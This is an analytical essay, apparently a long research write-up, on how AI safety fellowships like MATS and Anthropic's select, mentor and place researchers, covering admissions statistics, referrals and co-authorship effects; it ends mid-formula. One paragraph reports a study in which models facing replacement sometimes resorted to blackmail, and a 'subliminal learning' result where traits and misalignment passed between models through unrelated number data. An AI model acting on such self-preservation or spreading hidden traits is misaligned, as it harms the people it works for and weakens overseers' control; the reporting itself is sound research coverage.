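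Fourteen people got through by a second route, which was open to those who scored in the top tenth on the coding test, and mentors ranked five of them (36%). The write-up calls this a success because mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring regular finalists. But that comparison group averaged a composite score of 0.06 out of 4, which looks more like missing data than real scores. The 14 strong coders averaged 2.55, slightly higher than finalists in general, so it isn't clear why they needed an exception.

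Another 133 people reached the final stage because the language model had recommended them for particular streams. Mentors ranked 17% of them, compared with 19% of all empirical finalists. The model had recommended 15 of the 133 only for the stream of the mentor with the training program, and nine of those 15 were ranked, compared with 11% of the other 118. Automated matching found a few people whom the composite would have missed, but it was much worse than a mentor's prior knowledge at identifying people whom mentors would rank.

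### How well do selectors predict good work?

*C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in each of the three cohorts before summer 2026, applicants' scores on the CodeSignal coding test predicted who got into MATS but not which fellows their mentors would rate highly.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentor ratings | Fellows in the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
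| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

The analysis treats this as strong evidence for dropping the test. But mentors only rate people who got in, and this range restriction alone could hide a real link between coding ability and good work. If nearly everyone in the program is a good coder, differences in coding ability can't explain much of the variation in their performance.

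The size of the effect depends on how much selection narrows the spread of scores. Suppose that the correlation among all applicants would be r, and that the spread among fellows is a fraction u of the spread among applicants. If the test alone decides who gets in, the correlation among fellows is

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.30 and u = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.16, roughly half the original. But it can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one, and the three MATS figures average about −0.09. Chance could explain some of that, since with a sample of this size each figure is uncertain by about ±0.25.

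Another explanation is that applicants can make up for a weak coding score with strength in another area. Suppose a program scores coding and research out of 10 each and admits people whose scores total at least 16. One fellow has 9 for coding and 7 for research, and another has 7 for coding and 9 for research. If good work depends 30% on coding and 70% on research, the first fellow performs at 7.6 and the second at 8.4. The better coder does worse, even though better coding would improve anyone's work, because fellows near the cutoff who have high coding scores probably have weaker research scores.

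There are some signs that this happened at MATS. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for "mission alignment", their commitment to reducing AI risk (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). One would expect this if mentors accepted weaker coders who seemed more committed.

Repeating the result in three cohorts doesn't solve the problem, because all three have data only on people who got in. The results do show that MATS shouldn't use small differences in coding scores to choose between otherwise strong applicants, but not whether the test is useful for screening out people who would struggle with the code. MATS gave its summer 2026 applicants a new version of the test, and *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* finds that it added little information about mentors' preferences beyond what was already in the composite.

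The rest of the application did not predict performance very well either. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines test scores, education, past experience and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentor ratings in the three cohorts, so the summary's claim that the figure is always below 25% is wrong.

Even these percentages are probably too high, because the models were tested on the same people used to fit them. A model with about nine predictors and 55 fellows, as in the last cohort, would appear to explain around 17% of the variation even if every predictor were useless. The first cohort's model had fewer predictors, and its 8% is about what chance would give.

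MATS's switch to automated grading may not have helped. *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* applies part of the summer 2026 method to earlier applicants, using a language model to sort each person's experience by depth. The resulting categories explained 5–6% of the variation in mentor ratings, while the earlier central review explained 16–18%. Nobody has yet compared the full rubric's more detailed scores with how the summer 2026 fellows did.

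Part of the difficulty is that mentor ratings are a rough measure. Mentors score fellows on four qualities, but *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation. Separate reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the program, and *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that the correlation between their grades and the mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 to 0.06 over three cohorts. An application form is unlikely to predict who will do well if people who have seen the fellows' work can't agree on who is doing well.

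The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan made a similar point about judging newcomers in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). He worried that people were giving up on the field after one rejection from MATS or one bad conversation with a senior researcher. He argued that applications contain little information and that the qualities that matter in research, such as choosing good problems, are hard to see in someone who has barely started.

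An anonymous senior researcher sent Chan a small test of first impressions. They listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who were already motivated by AI safety, and rated how promising each had seemed then and seemed now. On a 10-point scale, the average change was 0.05, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. The standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most ratings were between 5 and 8. Of the two people who now looked best, one had seemed somewhat above average at first and the other below average.

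The researcher had to guess the first ratings years later, and knowing how people turned out may have influenced those guesses, which would probably make the first impressions look more accurate than they were. Chan's other examples are weaker evidence. He says that OpenAI twice rejected him for internships without an interview, and that Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, thought she had probably failed the usual coding standard for a bootcamp. Both had since done well, but people who gave up after a rejection, or kept trying and failed, are much less likely to appear in such a post.

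### Visas, location and full-time attendance

An applicant can do well on every test and still be unable to take the place. The MATS program that starts in January 2027 requires 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley or London. Exceptionally strong candidates with other major commitments can ask for 20 hours a week instead, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, but fellows in the United States on a J-1 exchange visa can't work part-time. MATS decides on remote participation case by case and describes it as an option for exceptional candidates.

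Despite these rules, MATS said when advertising its summer 2026 cohort that about half of its fellows were international. It now supports J-1 visas for people who need one to come to Berkeley. The listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* offered London as a fallback for people who couldn't get a US visa. But MATS doesn't provide visa support for London, so that fallback is mostly useful to people who can already enter and work in the UK.

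A J-1 visa can also cause problems later. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, warns its staff that a J-1 stay may bring a requirement to return home, which can affect their ability to get an H-1B work visa or permanent residency. A fellow who hopes to join a lab in San Francisco should check whether the requirement applies to them before accepting. The issue was less likely to arise until recently, because MATS's older *Frequently Asked Questions* told foreign fellows to come on B-1 business visas or, if their country qualified, without a visa.

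Anthropic has stricter rules for its fellows. They must work full-time, have permission to do so in the US, the UK or Canada, and live in that country during the program, even if they work remotely. This excludes, for instance, an engineer in India or Brazil who has no right to work in any of the three countries.

The same engineer could still apply for a permanent job at Anthropic. The company sponsors visas for regular employees and says it will make "every reasonable effort" to get one for anyone it offers a job, though it can't do this for every role or candidate. So it may help someone move to the US to join a safety team, even though it doesn't sponsor visas for the fellowship that could have helped them get the job.

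## Why do labs hire people they have already supervised?

A lab that hires a former fellow has already watched that person do the job. Research ability is hard to see in an application, and MATS's application data predicted mentors' later ratings only weakly. Interviews help, but they are short. An Anthropic mentor who meets a fellow every week for four months has around 17 conversations with them about a real problem, and sees their code, failed experiments and draft paper.

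The mentor also learns how much help the fellow needs. A new researcher who can't decide which experiment to run next will take up hours of a senior colleague's week that could have gone to research or to someone more promising. When a lab makes a bad hire, this lost time may be a bigger loss than the salary.

### The fellowship as a work trial

When Anthropic advertised for someone to lead its fellowship, the duties included helping decide how to judge fellows' performance and working with the company's recruiters to help successful fellows get full-time jobs at Anthropic and other safety organizations. At the time, fellows had to make good enough progress to stay for the full six months, so the program was already selecting among them well before anyone discussed a job.

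The offer rates suggest that Anthropic uses the trial to decide whom to hire. It has made offers to at most half of a cohort, whereas US law firms make offers to nearly all their summer students. Some of the people without an offer may have been good enough but missed out because there weren't enough jobs.

Supervising people before hiring them is an expensive way to assess them. On the older tracks, a fellow costs Anthropic about $65,000 in stipend and up to $60,000 in computing over four months. If 35% of fellows join the company, the cost is up to about $357,000 per hire, before counting mentors' time. But Anthropic also gets research out of the program, so what it learns about fellows is partly a by-product of work it wanted anyway.

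### What hiring managers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. A major problem for technical teams was a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so a team with money for a beginner may still be unable to take one on. Many teams therefore want people who can work almost independently from the start.

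Labs put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or in the word of a trusted colleague who has. They value this above interviews, credentials and even publications. They learn much less from ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

MATS Research calls these findings impressions rather than a quantitative study, and doesn't say how many of the 23 people worked at frontier labs. It also has an interest in concluding that fellowships are crucial for hiring, because it runs one and asks for donations at the end of the write-up. Still, it reports criticism of its own format from interviewees, who said that three-month projects are often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision.

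Some interviewees nonetheless wanted trials of only four weeks, which they thought would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. A shorter trial would produce less research, but it could show whether someone works well in a particular team. Judging independence takes longer. MATS grants most requests for an extension, so getting one doesn't distinguish a fellow much, but it gives the mentor more time to see what the fellow does without being told.

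Internal headcount rules also kept some larger organizations from hiring, even though they had senior people with time to supervise. At frontier labs, fellowships lead mainly to research roles. The engineers who build safety measures into a lab's products have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and outsiders can't practice this. Labs mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ, whose work they also know.

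AI tools seem to be making teams even more reluctant to hire beginners. Interviewees said that senior engineers notice and fix badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. They expected demand for junior technical staff who mainly carry out other people's plans to fall within two to five years. The interviewees were already short of supervisors when they made this forecast, and MATS Research hasn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up. If they are right, labs will have even more reason to want proof of judgment, which is harder to test in an afternoon than coding.

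### What a fellowship signals when thousands have one

Far more people now have a fellowship on their CV. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed what organizations and researchers had published about hiring in the field up to late April 2026. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships that year, three to four times the total number of MATS alumni. She doesn't explain how she got the estimate, and it may count repeat fellows twice.

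In research she had not yet published, she also found that many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which makes them harder to get into than MATS, with its 5.7% offer rate. But a low acceptance rate only shows that many people applied for few places. If a program chose 3% of its applicants by lottery, it would be just as hard to get into, but employers would learn nothing about a candidate's ability from seeing it on a CV.

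Real programs choose much better than a lottery, but they make plenty of mistakes. Żurek thinks they lose many promising people for fairly random reasons, partly because reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each. Many programs admit fewer people than they have room for. They may be maintaining a standard, or failing to recognize people who meet it.

Her review supports the interviewees' account of the supervisor shortage, but it isn't fully independent because it relies partly on the same interviews. She also warns that she had been in the field for only four months and that much of her information came from MATS and its co-executive director.

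Employers can still infer from a fellowship that someone selected the candidate and that the candidate was willing to spend months on safety. But it doesn't help them much in choosing between two former fellows. As more applicants complete fellowships, employers will face that choice more often and will have to rely on what the fellows produced and what their mentors think of them.

### Why some references count for more

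Economics departments have a similar problem when they choose PhD students. Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, studied 6,320 applications to one leading program between 2013 and 2019. Each applicant had GRE (standardized test) scores and at least three referees, who wrote letters and rated the applicant on four five-point scales. The researchers combined the test results into one score, and the referees' ratings and the wording of their letters into another.

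They start from a model of how a sensible committee would combine the two. Suppose the test score has a correlation of a with true ability and the reference score has a correlation of b. If both scores have the same spread and their errors are independent, the committee should weight them in this ratio:

weight on reference ÷ weight on test = [b ÷ (1 − b²)] × [(1 − a²) ÷ a]

If both correlations are 0.3, the ratio is 1. If the referee's judgment instead has a correlation of 0.6 with ability, the ratio rises to about 2.8, so doubling the correlation nearly triples the reference's relative weight. A lab can therefore care a great deal about who wrote a reference without favoring people in its own circle.

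The reference score affected admission to a top-ten program more than the test score did. Applicants also had a significantly better chance if their referees had written for many others in the pool. These frequent letter writers tended to be more productive researchers and were less likely to give everyone the highest rating. Their ratings also followed applicants' test scores more closely, which Bai and colleagues take as a sign that the ratings were more informative.

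That last result isn't enough on its own, because a rating that only repeated the test score would add nothing. Later careers provide better evidence. Both scores predicted who would become an assistant professor at a top-ten department, but only the reference score still did once the researchers accounted for the rank of the PhD program. The referees had apparently seen something that the tests didn't measure.

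However, the committees that hire assistant professors also read references and notice famous universities. If they share the tastes of the admissions committees, an applicant with the right referees could do well at both stages without being a better economist. Judging a fellowship by how many of its alumni the labs hire would have the same problem. Bai and colleagues conclude only that they can't reject the hypothesis that committees use information efficiently and fairly.

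They also point out that influential referees are scarce. Such referees are probably even scarcer in AI safety, where few people have supervised enough fellows to compare them. A mentor who has worked with 20 fellows can say that one is among the best three, but a physics professor who has never supervised a safety project can't, even if their student is just as good. This may be one reason MATS applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization did better than others.

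### Do referrals contain real information?

Experiments provide the strongest evidence that referrers know something useful about workers that employers can't see. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, ran three experiments in an online labor market to find out why employers prefer referred workers. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, the sample of 1,266 people consisted of referrers, the workers they referred and workers without a referral. Referred workers performed better and were more likely to stay than their visible characteristics would suggest.

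Referred workers did particularly well when they worked directly with the person who had referred them. If this is also true of research, a fellow is worth more to their own mentor's team than to another lab with an identical job, and that team could reasonably prefer its own fellow to a slightly stronger stranger. But a fellow's success with one mentor would also partly reflect how well the two work together, so another team shouldn't expect quite the same performance.

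The advantage looks smaller in ordinary companies. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) draws on personnel records from nine large firms in call centers, trucking and high-tech. Referred applicants were more likely than others to get an offer and to accept it, although their skills looked similar. Once hired, they were about as productive as other hires on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred high-tech workers produced more patents.

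Patents are the closest of these measures to research, and referred workers do better on them. The other results suggest that a company can often find equally good workers without referrals. But an employee who refers a friend may know little about the friend's work, while a fellowship mentor has supervised the fellow's work for months. A mentor's recommendation should therefore be more informative than the average referral in these firms.

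### The people nobody tries out

A lab that makes good use of what it knows about its fellows can still overlook equally able people it knows nothing about. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, explains why employers in general may try out too few newcomers. In his model, talent becomes visible only on the job, and then everyone can see it. An employer who hires a newcomer bears the cost if the newcomer does badly. If the newcomer is brilliant, other employers bid for them, and the newcomer gets most of the benefit. Newcomers could solve this by paying for their own trial or promising to stay at a low wage, but Terviö assumes they can do neither. Employers therefore compete for people with a track record, including many who aren't especially good.

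A simple example shows how this can weaken the workforce. Suppose newcomers' talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, one year of work reveals it, and anyone who stays on works for ten more years. An average newcomer scores 50, so an employer who thinks only about the coming year will prefer any experienced worker above 50. Over the long run, a much higher cutoff produces a better workforce, because each vacancy is a chance to find someone exceptional.

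| Who stays after the first year | Share of newcomers who stay | Their average talent | Average talent of all workers | Jobs held by newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above 50 | 50% | 75 | 70.8 | 17% |
| Only those above 77 | 23% | 88.5 | 76.8 | 30% |

The higher cutoff requires many more newcomers, and the example ignores the work of supervising them, which may be the main burden in AI safety. Suppose supervising each newcomer takes away 25 points of output. The best long-run cutoff then falls from 77 to 70, but an employer who looks only a year ahead will now keep anyone above 25. A shortage of supervisors is a reason to try out fewer people, but it also widens the gap between the best cutoff for one employer this year and the best cutoff for the field.

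Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, looked for this pattern in four decades of performance records from one labor market. More than a fifth of experienced hires were less able than the average recent newcomer. About 40% fell below the ability cutoff that would have been best in the long run. Replacing those workers with newcomers would have raised average ability by a modest 0.1 standard deviations. The gain could be larger or smaller in research, where performance is much harder to measure.

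Fellowships reduce the problem because they are the kind of trial that the employers in Terviö's model don't want to pay for. Donors fund many of the places at MATS, and fellows accept temporary work for the chance to show what they can do. A lab that runs its own fellowship also has an advantage those employers lack, because rivals can read a fellow's paper but don't know how much of it was the fellow's idea. The lab therefore has a better chance of hiring a good fellow before others notice them.

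That gives labs a possible reason to keep what they know to themselves. Vohra (2025), in *Unraveling and Inefficient Matching*, models a market in which firms hire workers early, on little information, to stop rivals from learning how good the workers are. The motive disappears when firms can easily judge their rivals' workers. Anthropic doesn't appear to behave like the secretive firms in this model, since it encourages fellows to publish and asked its program lead to help place them at other organizations. Even so, a mentor's private opinion is much more useful to their own lab than to others.

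Sharing such opinions can help beginners find work. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), the economist Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers in an online marketplace and gave them either brief or detailed public evaluations. Being hired and receiving a detailed evaluation each substantially improved workers' later employment. Because she chose the workers at random, the benefit can't have come from picking better people. Some able workers had evidently been struggling because employers had no information about them.

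Several people whom MATS Research interviewed wanted each mentor to give a standard evaluation of their fellows, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Pallais's experiment suggests that this would help good fellows whose mentors aren't well known. It wouldn't necessarily create more jobs. If the number of supervisors limits how many people a lab can hire, a better evaluation may only put one fellow ahead of another. It also wouldn't help people who never got a fellowship.

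Referrals can leave out whole groups in the same way. Bai and colleagues describe an experiment in Malawi in which men referred fewer women, even when they could refer highly qualified ones. An employer who considered only referred candidates could have treated them all fairly and still missed those women.

A fellowship could miss many able people even if its mentors are excellent judges. Suppose that ten of every 100 applicants would make excellent researchers, and that screening passes eight of them along with 18 of the other 90. If the program has five places and can't distinguish between the 26 who remain, it will admit one or two excellent people on average. Mentors may then identify them perfectly, and the lab that hires them will have good reason to be satisfied, but eight or nine of the original ten will never have had a trial. Some of those will get into another program or succeed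 the next year, and others will give up or find work in a different field. These numbers are invented, except for the five places per 100 applicants, which is close to MATS's offer rate.

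## What does writing papers with lab staff do for an early career?

Many fellows hope to co-author a paper with a lab researcher. Working on it can teach them to choose a good problem, drop a failing experiment early and write up results convincingly. They can use those skills in any later job, even if few people read the paper.

A joint project also comes with resources. Anthropic's fellows mostly work with public tools rather than secret models, so they mainly gain a computing budget that few beginners could afford and a mentor who knows how to spend it well.

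The mentor's name brings the paper more readers, and the mentor can later tell an employer how good the fellow is. These benefits depend on who the mentor is, and a fellow could get them without learning anything. So if people who publish with famous researchers go on to do well, that alone doesn't show that they became better researchers.

### Who gets the credit?

Readers who have never heard of the junior author may assume that the famous co-author had the ideas. This is part of what Merton called the Matthew effect. A joint paper is more likely to be good and to find readers, but it is weaker evidence about the junior author than a good paper they wrote alone.

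An example with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose half of all junior researchers are strong. Alone, a strong one has a 50% chance of writing a good paper and a weak one has a 10% chance. With a famous mentor, the chances rise to 80% and 60%. A reader who sees a good solo paper should then think its author is strong with probability

0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.10) = 83%

For a good joint paper, the figure is only

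0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.60) = 57%

Now suppose an employer asks the mentor who did the work. If the mentor would say "the fellow led it" about 70% of strong fellows and 20% of weak ones, hearing this raises the probability that the fellow is strong from 57% to about 82%, which recovers nearly all the information lost because the paper also had a famous name on it.

Employers who know the mentor can therefore largely find out what the fellow contributed, and the mentor's own lab hardly needs to ask. Author order helps too, because the first author of a machine learning paper usually did most of the work. Credit is harder to judge when a fellow applies to a university or funder where nobody knows the mentor. A joint paper should help most at the lab that co-wrote it, which gives the fellow another reason to stay there.

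### Careers after an early paper with a top scientist

Studies of other sciences give some idea of how much a well-known co-author helps. Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, followed 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics. All of them started publishing between 1980 and 1998, had careers of at least 20 years and published at least ten papers. A "top scientist" was anyone among the 5% most cited authors in their field in a given year. About 31% of the researchers wrote a paper with a top scientist in their first three years.

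The advantage was largest for people with unremarkable starts. Among people outside the top tenth for early papers, early citations and institutional prestige, 27.2% of those with an early top co-author were top scientists in the twentieth year of their careers, compared with 15.7% of those without one. Among people in the top tenth on all three measures, more than three quarters became top scientists, and an early top co-author made no detectable difference.

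Those groups are broad, so Li and colleagues also compared individuals. Among researchers with no more than ten citations in their first three years, they paired people with similar institutional prestige, numbers of papers and citations. Only one person in each pair had written with a top scientist. The table gives the average citations each group received in years 4 to 20, excluding citations to their earliest papers.

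| Field | Pairs | With an early top co-author | Without | Difference | Difference per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biology | 468 | 316 | 247 | 28% | 24% |
| Chemistry | 1,443 | 260 | 210 | 24% | 14% |
| Neuroscience | 1,602 | 315 | 273 | 15% | 21% |
| Physics | 1,362 | 343 | 249 | 38% | 18% |

All these differences were statistically significant. People with an early top co-author also later worked with top scientists more often, by 33% in cell biology and 79% in chemistry, even excluding those they had already worked with, so writing one paper with a top scientist apparently makes another more likely.

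Some of the extra citations could come from having famous names on later papers. When Li and colleagues looked only at later papers without a top scientist, most groups still had an advantage in the pooled data. Within single fields, the advantage was mostly significant only for people whose early records were strong on one measure or none.

The effect looks smaller in their regressions, which include researchers with strong early records and adjust for prestige, papers and citations. An early top co-author multiplied the odds of becoming a top scientist by 1.14 to 1.19, depending on the field. For someone with the average chance of about 25%, that would raise it to 27 or 28%.

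### What matching can rule out

The matched pairs show that the people with top co-authors didn't do better just because they had started at more prestigious institutions or already had more papers or citations.

But matching can't account for qualities that don't show up in a publication record. A top scientist who meets two students with identical records may see that one asks much better questions, and choose to work with that one. Suppose co-authorship has no effect on citations, and strong researchers eventually receive 400 while others receive 200. If 70% of those with a top co-author are strong, compared with 40% of those without, the averages will be 340 and 280, a 21% difference that is similar to the real ones.

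Li and colleagues acknowledge that top scientists may attract the best students and that their data can't settle the matter. They still think the collaboration itself is the more plausible cause, because the pattern is so consistent. But that consistency is weak evidence, since top scientists in all four fields presumably try to pick good students.

Matching on early citations may also make the study understate the benefit. A famous co-author may have attracted some of those citations, in which case the person in the pair who earned the same number without help could be the better researcher. The study didn't match pairs on how many collaborators each person had. When Li and colleagues added that number, most results held, but they became statistically weaker in chemistry and neuroscience, so part of the apparent benefit may come from belonging to a larger group.

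The study also includes only people who stayed in research for 20 years, so it can't show whether a top co-author helps someone stay through the first five, which is closer to what a fellow looking for a first job wants to know.

Studying only people who succeeded is even less informative. *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) examined the early careers of the world's 100 most prominent researchers across eight fields. Over 95% had at least one of four advantages in their first five years, such as a job at a top-25 university or a paper with another prominent researcher. But many people who never became prominent must have had one of these advantages too, and we can't tell from the 95% how many.

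### The chaperone effect

A senior co-author may also pass on knowledge of how to publish in a particular venue. Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018), in *The Chaperone Effect in Scientific Publishing*, studied about six million papers published in 386 journals between 1960 and 2012. They treated the last author of each paper as its leader, as is conventional in many sciences. Among people leading a paper in a journal for the first time, they distinguished "chaperoned" leaders, who had already published there as junior authors, from "new" leaders, who had never published there.

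For each journal, they divided the number of chaperoned leaders by the number of new ones:

c = chaperoned ÷ new

This ratio also depends on how large teams are and how much people publish. To correct for that, they shuffled the order of names within every paper, calculated the ratio again and divided the real one by the shuffled one:

C = c ÷ c(shuffled)

If a journal had 60 chaperoned leaders and 40 new ones, c would be 1.5. If shuffling gave 50 of each, C would also be 1.5, meaning people moved from junior author to leader more often than random name order would produce.

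| Field | Average C |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.73 |
| Physics | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 1.01 |
| Medicine | 1.21 |
| Biology | 1.41 |
| *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* | 1.68 |

Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, so the low figure for mathematics may be a poor measure of mentoring. The effect was strongest in the three famous general journals. At *Nature*, the chance that a junior author would later lead a paper there rose from 10% after one paper to nearly 20% after four. At the specialist journal *Physical Review D*, it was 25% regardless of how many junior papers someone had.

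Sekara and colleagues interpret this as learning. Junior authors see how a senior colleague frames a result, writes to the editors and answers reviewers, and can later do it themselves. Another possibility is that editors favor people they know. Neveu and Neveu (*Reputation shortcoming in academic publishing*, 2025) analyzed three decades of papers in 33 *Nature* journals and found links between publication and reputation with individual editors. The number of papers by editors' former co-authors and by authors with a record in *Nature* journals changed when journals introduced a policy on non-financial conflicts of interest.

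Sekara and colleagues found that new leaders' papers in *Nature* received only half as many citations over five years as those of chaperoned or established leaders. They had expected something like the opposite, because outsiders' accepted papers should have been better than average if editors were simply holding them to a higher standard. The result favors the learning explanation, although readers may also cite authors because they have heard of them.

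The data don't include rejected papers, so the study can't show how much a chaperone improves someone's chance of acceptance. It also doesn't correct for the tendency of good students to find good mentors. Machine learning conferences usually hide authors' names from reviewers, which should reduce favoritism, but a fellow can still learn from a mentor what reviewers object to.

### Evidence from AI safety papers

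No co-authorship study appears to have followed AI safety researchers into their jobs. The closest is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It examined how often people who work on AI safety collaborate with people who work on AI ethics, which focuses on harms such as bias. 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities.

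Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities. A newcomer who writes with one of these people becomes close to many others in the network. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of it reflects how unevenly connected researchers are in general.

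The map can't show how lab co-authors affect beginners' careers. It doesn't record employers or later jobs, and it leaves out preprints, which many safety researchers rely on. The author network also drops the 78% of authors with only one paper in the data, a group that would include most fellows who had just published for the first time.

### Anthropic's fellowship papers

Anthropic said in January 2026 that over 80% of fellows in its previous cohorts had produced papers. A University of Chicago page about the program gives that figure for only "one of our earlier cohorts". In the latest figures, over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. The lower figure doesn't necessarily show a decline, because some papers may be unfinished and producing a paper is easier than publishing one.

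Some of these projects became well known. In one, fellows put 16 leading models from several companies into a simulated business, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict over goals, models from all the companies sometimes did harmful things, including blackmail. In another project, on "subliminal learning", fellows trained a model on number sequences generated by a model that liked owls. The newly trained model came to like owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misalignment could spread the same way, but only when both models shared a base model.

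A paper written with lab staff gives a fellow something impressive to show any employer, and the lab may also use the work itself. Anthropic says that a fellow's method for quickly blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) became a key part of its safeguards for models at its ASL-3 safety level. That gave the company an obvious reason to hire the person who understood the method best.

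The January posting names six lead fellows on three papers, about subliminal learning, attacks on blockchain contracts and tools for tracing a model's internal steps. It doesn't list where they went next, so we can't use it to count how many later joined Anthropic. Even if we could, a count based on six people would be very uncertain. If each had a 35% chance of joining, roughly the rate Anthropic reports for all its fellows, luck alone could easily produce any number from zero to four.

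Counting only famous papers would also inflate the apparent hiring rate. Suppose 35 of 100 fellows join the lab, including 12 of the 20 whose papers became well known. The rate would be 60% among those 20, but 29% among the other 80. A lab can also help make a paper famous after hiring its author, by giving them time to extend it and publicizing the result. A fair count would start from a full list of fellows, including those who never published.

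Having a paper isn't enough to get hired. Over 65% of fellows have published, but the share who joined Anthropic is closer to a third, so many must have published with its staff and gone elsewhere. Some may have preferred another job.

### Which MATS fellows publish?

MATS has better data on which fellows publish, though not on their co-authors. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the same unsigned MATS analysis as the admissions figures, links fellows' applications to a tracker of their later papers. It lists each fellow under the last cohort they took part in, so those who stayed for the extension appear separately.

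| Cohort | Published, no extension | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – |

Across cohorts 5 to 8, 75% of fellows who did an extension published something, compared with 59% of those who didn't. The extension gives people months of paid time to finish a paper, so it probably helps. But fellows whose projects are going well may also be more likely to stay on. Cohort 9's publication rate was 14%, largely because its fellows had only had about six months to publish.

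MATS then tries to predict who published, using much the same application data it used to predict mentors' ratings. The models have AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, which the summary calls a moderate signal. But MATS tested these models, like the ones for mentors' ratings, on the same people it had used to fit them. For cohort 9, with about nine predictors and 13 published fellows out of 87, an approximate calculation gives an AUC of 0.75 for pure noise, and the reported figure is 0.753. The results for cohorts 6 and 7 are also about what noise would produce, and cohort 8 has only 21 people.

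For cohorts 6 to 8, the models also cover only people who didn't do an extension. They leave out most of the fellows who published, including nearly everyone in cohort 6's extension, the most productive group, whose members had a median of three papers.

According to the summary, the best single predictor in cohorts 8 and 9 was the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record. That is plausible, since people who have published know how to do it and may arrive with unfinished papers. MATS (2026), the overview of the whole analysis, goes further and calls this score the "most consistent signal across cohorts". However, only two cohorts had the score, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds no feature that consistently predicted mentors' ratings. A program that relied on the score would also favor applicants who had already found someone to publish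 with.

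## Do early ties compound, or do the programs pick people who would have succeeded anyway?

A MATS applicant with a referee at an AI safety organization has a better chance of becoming a fellow, most fellows eventually publish, and many then find safety jobs. Perhaps each success raises the chance of the next, because a mentor helps a fellow publish, and the paper and the mentor's reference then help the fellow get a job. In that case, someone who misses the first step falls further behind at every later one. Or perhaps some people are able enough to succeed at every stage and would have reached a lab without the fellowship.

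If early success compounds, an unlucky rejection can keep someone from a career in alignment, and a program that adds places also increases the number of researchers. If able people would succeed anyway, a fellowship mostly helps employers find them sooner. Both could be partly true, so the practical question is how much of fellows' success the programs cause.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton based his account on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. He noted that recognition brings better facilities, which help a scientist do the next piece of work.

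A junior scientist may get little recognition for a paper with a famous co-author, but if they later do good independent work, colleagues sometimes revise their view of who contributed what to the old paper. A fellow's first paper with a lab researcher could likewise bring them more recognition years later.

Merton also used the phrase "the 41st chair" for people who just miss out, after the French Academy, which has 40 seats and never gave one to Descartes, Molière or Proust. He blamed the fixed number of seats more than bad judgment. MATS had a similar group in summer 2026, when mentors ranked 63 people who didn't get an offer. If they were about as good as the fellows, comparing the two groups' later careers would show roughly what effect the fellowship had.

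Without such a comparison, the evidence is ambiguous. Merton cites research showing that scientists who received recognition early were more productive later. That would happen if recognition helped them, but also if the most productive scientists earned recognition early and stayed productive.

### Three gates, two explanations

Suppose joining a lab's safety team takes three steps. Someone has a 10% chance of getting a fellowship, then a 30% chance of producing a strong paper, then a 40% chance of getting a job offer. Their chance of completing all three is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 1.2%.

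Now suppose that an early tie to the field multiplies the odds of passing each gate by 1.5. If p is the chance of passing, the odds are

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

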